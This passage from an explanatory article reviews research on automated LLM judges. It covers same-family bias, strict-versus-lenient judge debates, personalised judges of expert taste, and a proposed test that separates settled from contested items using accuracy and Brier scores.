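Automatic judges from the same company are especially poor checks on one another. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that model family partly explained the agreement among judges of computer-generated debates, and suggested shared training data as the reason.

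Automatic judges can still do better than people who lack the relevant training. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied whether a chatbot's sympathetic replies also endorsed the user's version of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Two language models substantially agreed with clinically trained raters. A majority vote of lay people caught only 60 per cent of the endorsements that both trained raters found. The trained raters agreed on these cases, and the judges had precise definitions to apply, so the result is weak evidence about items that divide clinicians.

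### When judges debate until they agree

Another method has several automatic judges discuss each item and revise their scores. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond Consensus* (not the survey of the same name). They assigned one copy of a model to be strict and another to be lenient. Each copy received the other's score and reasons over four rounds, and the final result was the average of their last scores.

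The researchers tried this with six models on 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles, all rated by people on a five-point scale. They measured the typical error as the square root of the average squared difference from the average human rating.

| Method | Error on essays | Error on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 0.733 | 0.687 |
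| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.884 |

The strict judge influenced the debated scores more than the lenient judge did. On essays, strict judges working alone gave an average of 2.73 and lenient judges about 3.57, so an even compromise would have been 3.15. The debating judges ended at 2.90, while the human average was 3.49. With one Qwen model, the gap between the two judges fell from a full point to less than a tenth of a point after one round, but the score they agreed on was far too low. Someone who checked only whether the judges agreed would have wrongly concluded that the method had worked.

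Song and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to the strict role, since two neutral judges did much less. Their strict prompt told the model to assume that a summary was flawed, while the lenient one mostly gave the benefit of the doubt, so different wording might have made the test fairer. The researchers also compared each score with the average of two or three people's scores, which a method could match perfectly without showing anything about how those people differed.

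Other studies find the same tendency in discussions about values and policy. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a group of agents usually reached the position the underlying model gave when asked directly. The discussion could also lose facts. The group's final answer was wrong 19.2 per cent of the time on a set of moral cases that a single model had judged correctly. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that using a different model for each point of view reduced artificial consensus. But when Song and colleagues gave the strict and lenient roles to different models, none of the pairs beat the best single judge. Using different models may preserve disagreement without making the average more accurate, and a developer has to decide which of the two it wants.

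### Imitating the panel or one expert

If experts disagree, the developer may want a judge that imitates a particular expert. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) compared such personalized judges with aggregate ones on PBIG-DATA, which contains 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that language models developed from patents. The experts scored qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Their agreement was often close to zero. Among experts in language technology, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.23 for whether customers needed the product to 0.48 for market size.

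The researchers gave a language model up to nine scored examples before asking it to predict one expert's score for a new idea. The same expert had scored the examples given to a personalised judge, while other experts had scored those given to an aggregate judge. The personalised judge's predictions were closer to the expert's scores on most qualities. In one case, an expert gave an idea for customising medical records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalised judge also predicted 2, while the aggregate judge predicted 4.

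Some of this advantage could come from learning how strict the expert is. To check, the researchers looked at which ideas each judge placed in its top half, a measure that doesn't depend on strictness.

| Quality | Expert's top half that the aggregate judge also chose | The same, for the personalised judge |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | 48.6% | 66.7% |
| Technical validity | 45.5% | 62.1% |
| Specificity | 59.4% | 63.8% |
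| Customers' need | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Competitive advantage | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Innovativeness | 68.1% | 56.0% |

On market size and technical validity, the judge seems to have learned something about the expert's taste as well as her strictness, but on innovativeness the other experts' examples were more useful than her own.

However, the researchers scored both judges against the one expert that the personalised judge imitated. They did not test which judge better predicted the panel's average or spread, so the study does not settle which one a company should use. If one partner makes the investment decisions, the company might want a judge that imitates her. To learn how a whole panel would react, it could run a personalised judge for each expert and report all the scores, after checking that their spread matches the real panel's.

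Hirota and colleagues also argue that the disagreement is structured and not just noise, because experts overlapped more in the ideas they placed above their own median than alpha would suggest. They measured overlap as the number of ideas both experts chose, divided by the number at least one chose. Two people who each picked half the ideas at random would have an overlap of about a third and an alpha of about zero, so an overlap higher than alpha is not enough to show a shared structure. The success of the personalised judges is better evidence.

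### Criteria that experts can't fully state

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tests whether telling a personalised judge how an expert decides improves it. Nine experts from the same business-idea project described their backgrounds, wrote down their criteria and explained their scores for some examples. The researchers put this information into a small Llama model by editing its weights, then counted how often the model gave exactly the expert's score.

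Adding the stated criteria to the background information lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points. Accuracy stayed the same for one and rose slightly for the other. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be after-the-fact justifications.

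The model's limitations are at least as likely an explanation. Its average accuracy was 4 per cent on innovativeness and 6 per cent on customers' need. Random guessing on a five-point scale would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so the model must have been favouring scores that the experts rarely gave. That could happen even with clear criteria. The researchers tested only one small model and one editing method, and a stronger model that simply read the criteria might have used them better.

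The experts also changed most of their scores when they rescored some proposals about three months later. Of the new scores, 37.5 per cent were the same, 37.5 per cent were a point higher and 25 per cent were a point lower. The researchers don't say how many scores this covers, and as few as eight would produce those percentages. The most accurate version of the model matched one expert 46 per cent of the time. If a larger sample confirmed how often experts change their scores, that result would be better than it sounds, because she might match herself only about as often.

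### Items with more than one correct rating

So far, each expert has had to choose one verdict, but a clinician may think that both accepting and rejecting a reply would be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies items that have several correct ratings. The judge that the researchers chose by commonly used methods performed 34 per cent worse than the one they chose by allowing for such items. They found that it matters how a developer asks for ratings, combines them and compares them.

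A 6–4 split can come from ten unsure experts or from two firm camps. Another way to tell these apart is to ask each expert to mark every verdict she could defend. Unsure experts would mark both, and the developer shouldn't penalise a judge for either. Experts in firm camps would each mark only one, and a judge that always accepts would be giving only one camp's verdict.

### A test for settled and contested items

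The developer should sort the test items before it looks at the judge's answers. An item is settled if an outside source gives the answer, or if experts who review the reasons agree that one side made a mistake. It is contested if the reviewers accept both sides' reasons. The developer should repair items with missing facts or unclear instructions, or set them aside and report the number.

Different experts should do the sorting and the scoring. Otherwise the same chance disagreements will affect both and partly determine the judge's results. With ten experts, five could sort the items and the other five could provide the verdicts for the test.

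| | Settled items | Contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Accuracy, separately for good and bad replies | Brier score against individual experts |
| Compare the judge with | The experts' own accuracy | A judge that always backs the majority, and one that gives the same forecast for every item |
| Further check | Which of its errors could cause harm | How often it sides with each school |

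The constant forecast is a useful comparison because a judge might learn that clinicians often split 60–40 without learning which replies divide them. If the judge's probabilities are no more accurate than a forecast of 60 per cent for every reply, they add no information about particular replies.

Suppose a test has 150 settled items and 50 contested ones, and 60 per cent of experts accept the reply to each contested item. Judge A forecasts 100 per cent acceptance for every contested reply. Judge B forecasts 65 per cent for 35 of them and 45 per cent for the other 15.

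| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on settled items | 138 of 150 (92%) | 147 of 150 (98%) |
| Matches the majority on contested items | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy against the majority | 94% | 91% |
| Brier score on contested items (best possible: 0.24) | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A developer that looked only at overall accuracy would choose Judge A, even though it makes four times as many mistakes on settled questions and misrepresents the experts on the rest. In this example, the constant forecast of 60 per cent would also narrowly beat Judge B, because the contested items all have the same split. The split varies among real items, so a good judge can detect differences that a constant forecast misses.

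The developer should also run the judge more than once, reverse the order of any pairs, and avoid a judge from the same family as the chatbot. Even then, the developer still needs to show some of the chatbot's replies to experts from each school. Suppose 60 per cent of clinicians are lenient and 40 per cent are strict. One version of the chatbot writes replies that 95 per cent of the lenient clinicians and 30 per cent of the strict ones would accept, for an average of 69 per cent. For another version, the figures are 70 and 65 per cent, for an average of 68. The averages are nearly identical, but only the second version's replies would be acceptable to most strict clinicians.
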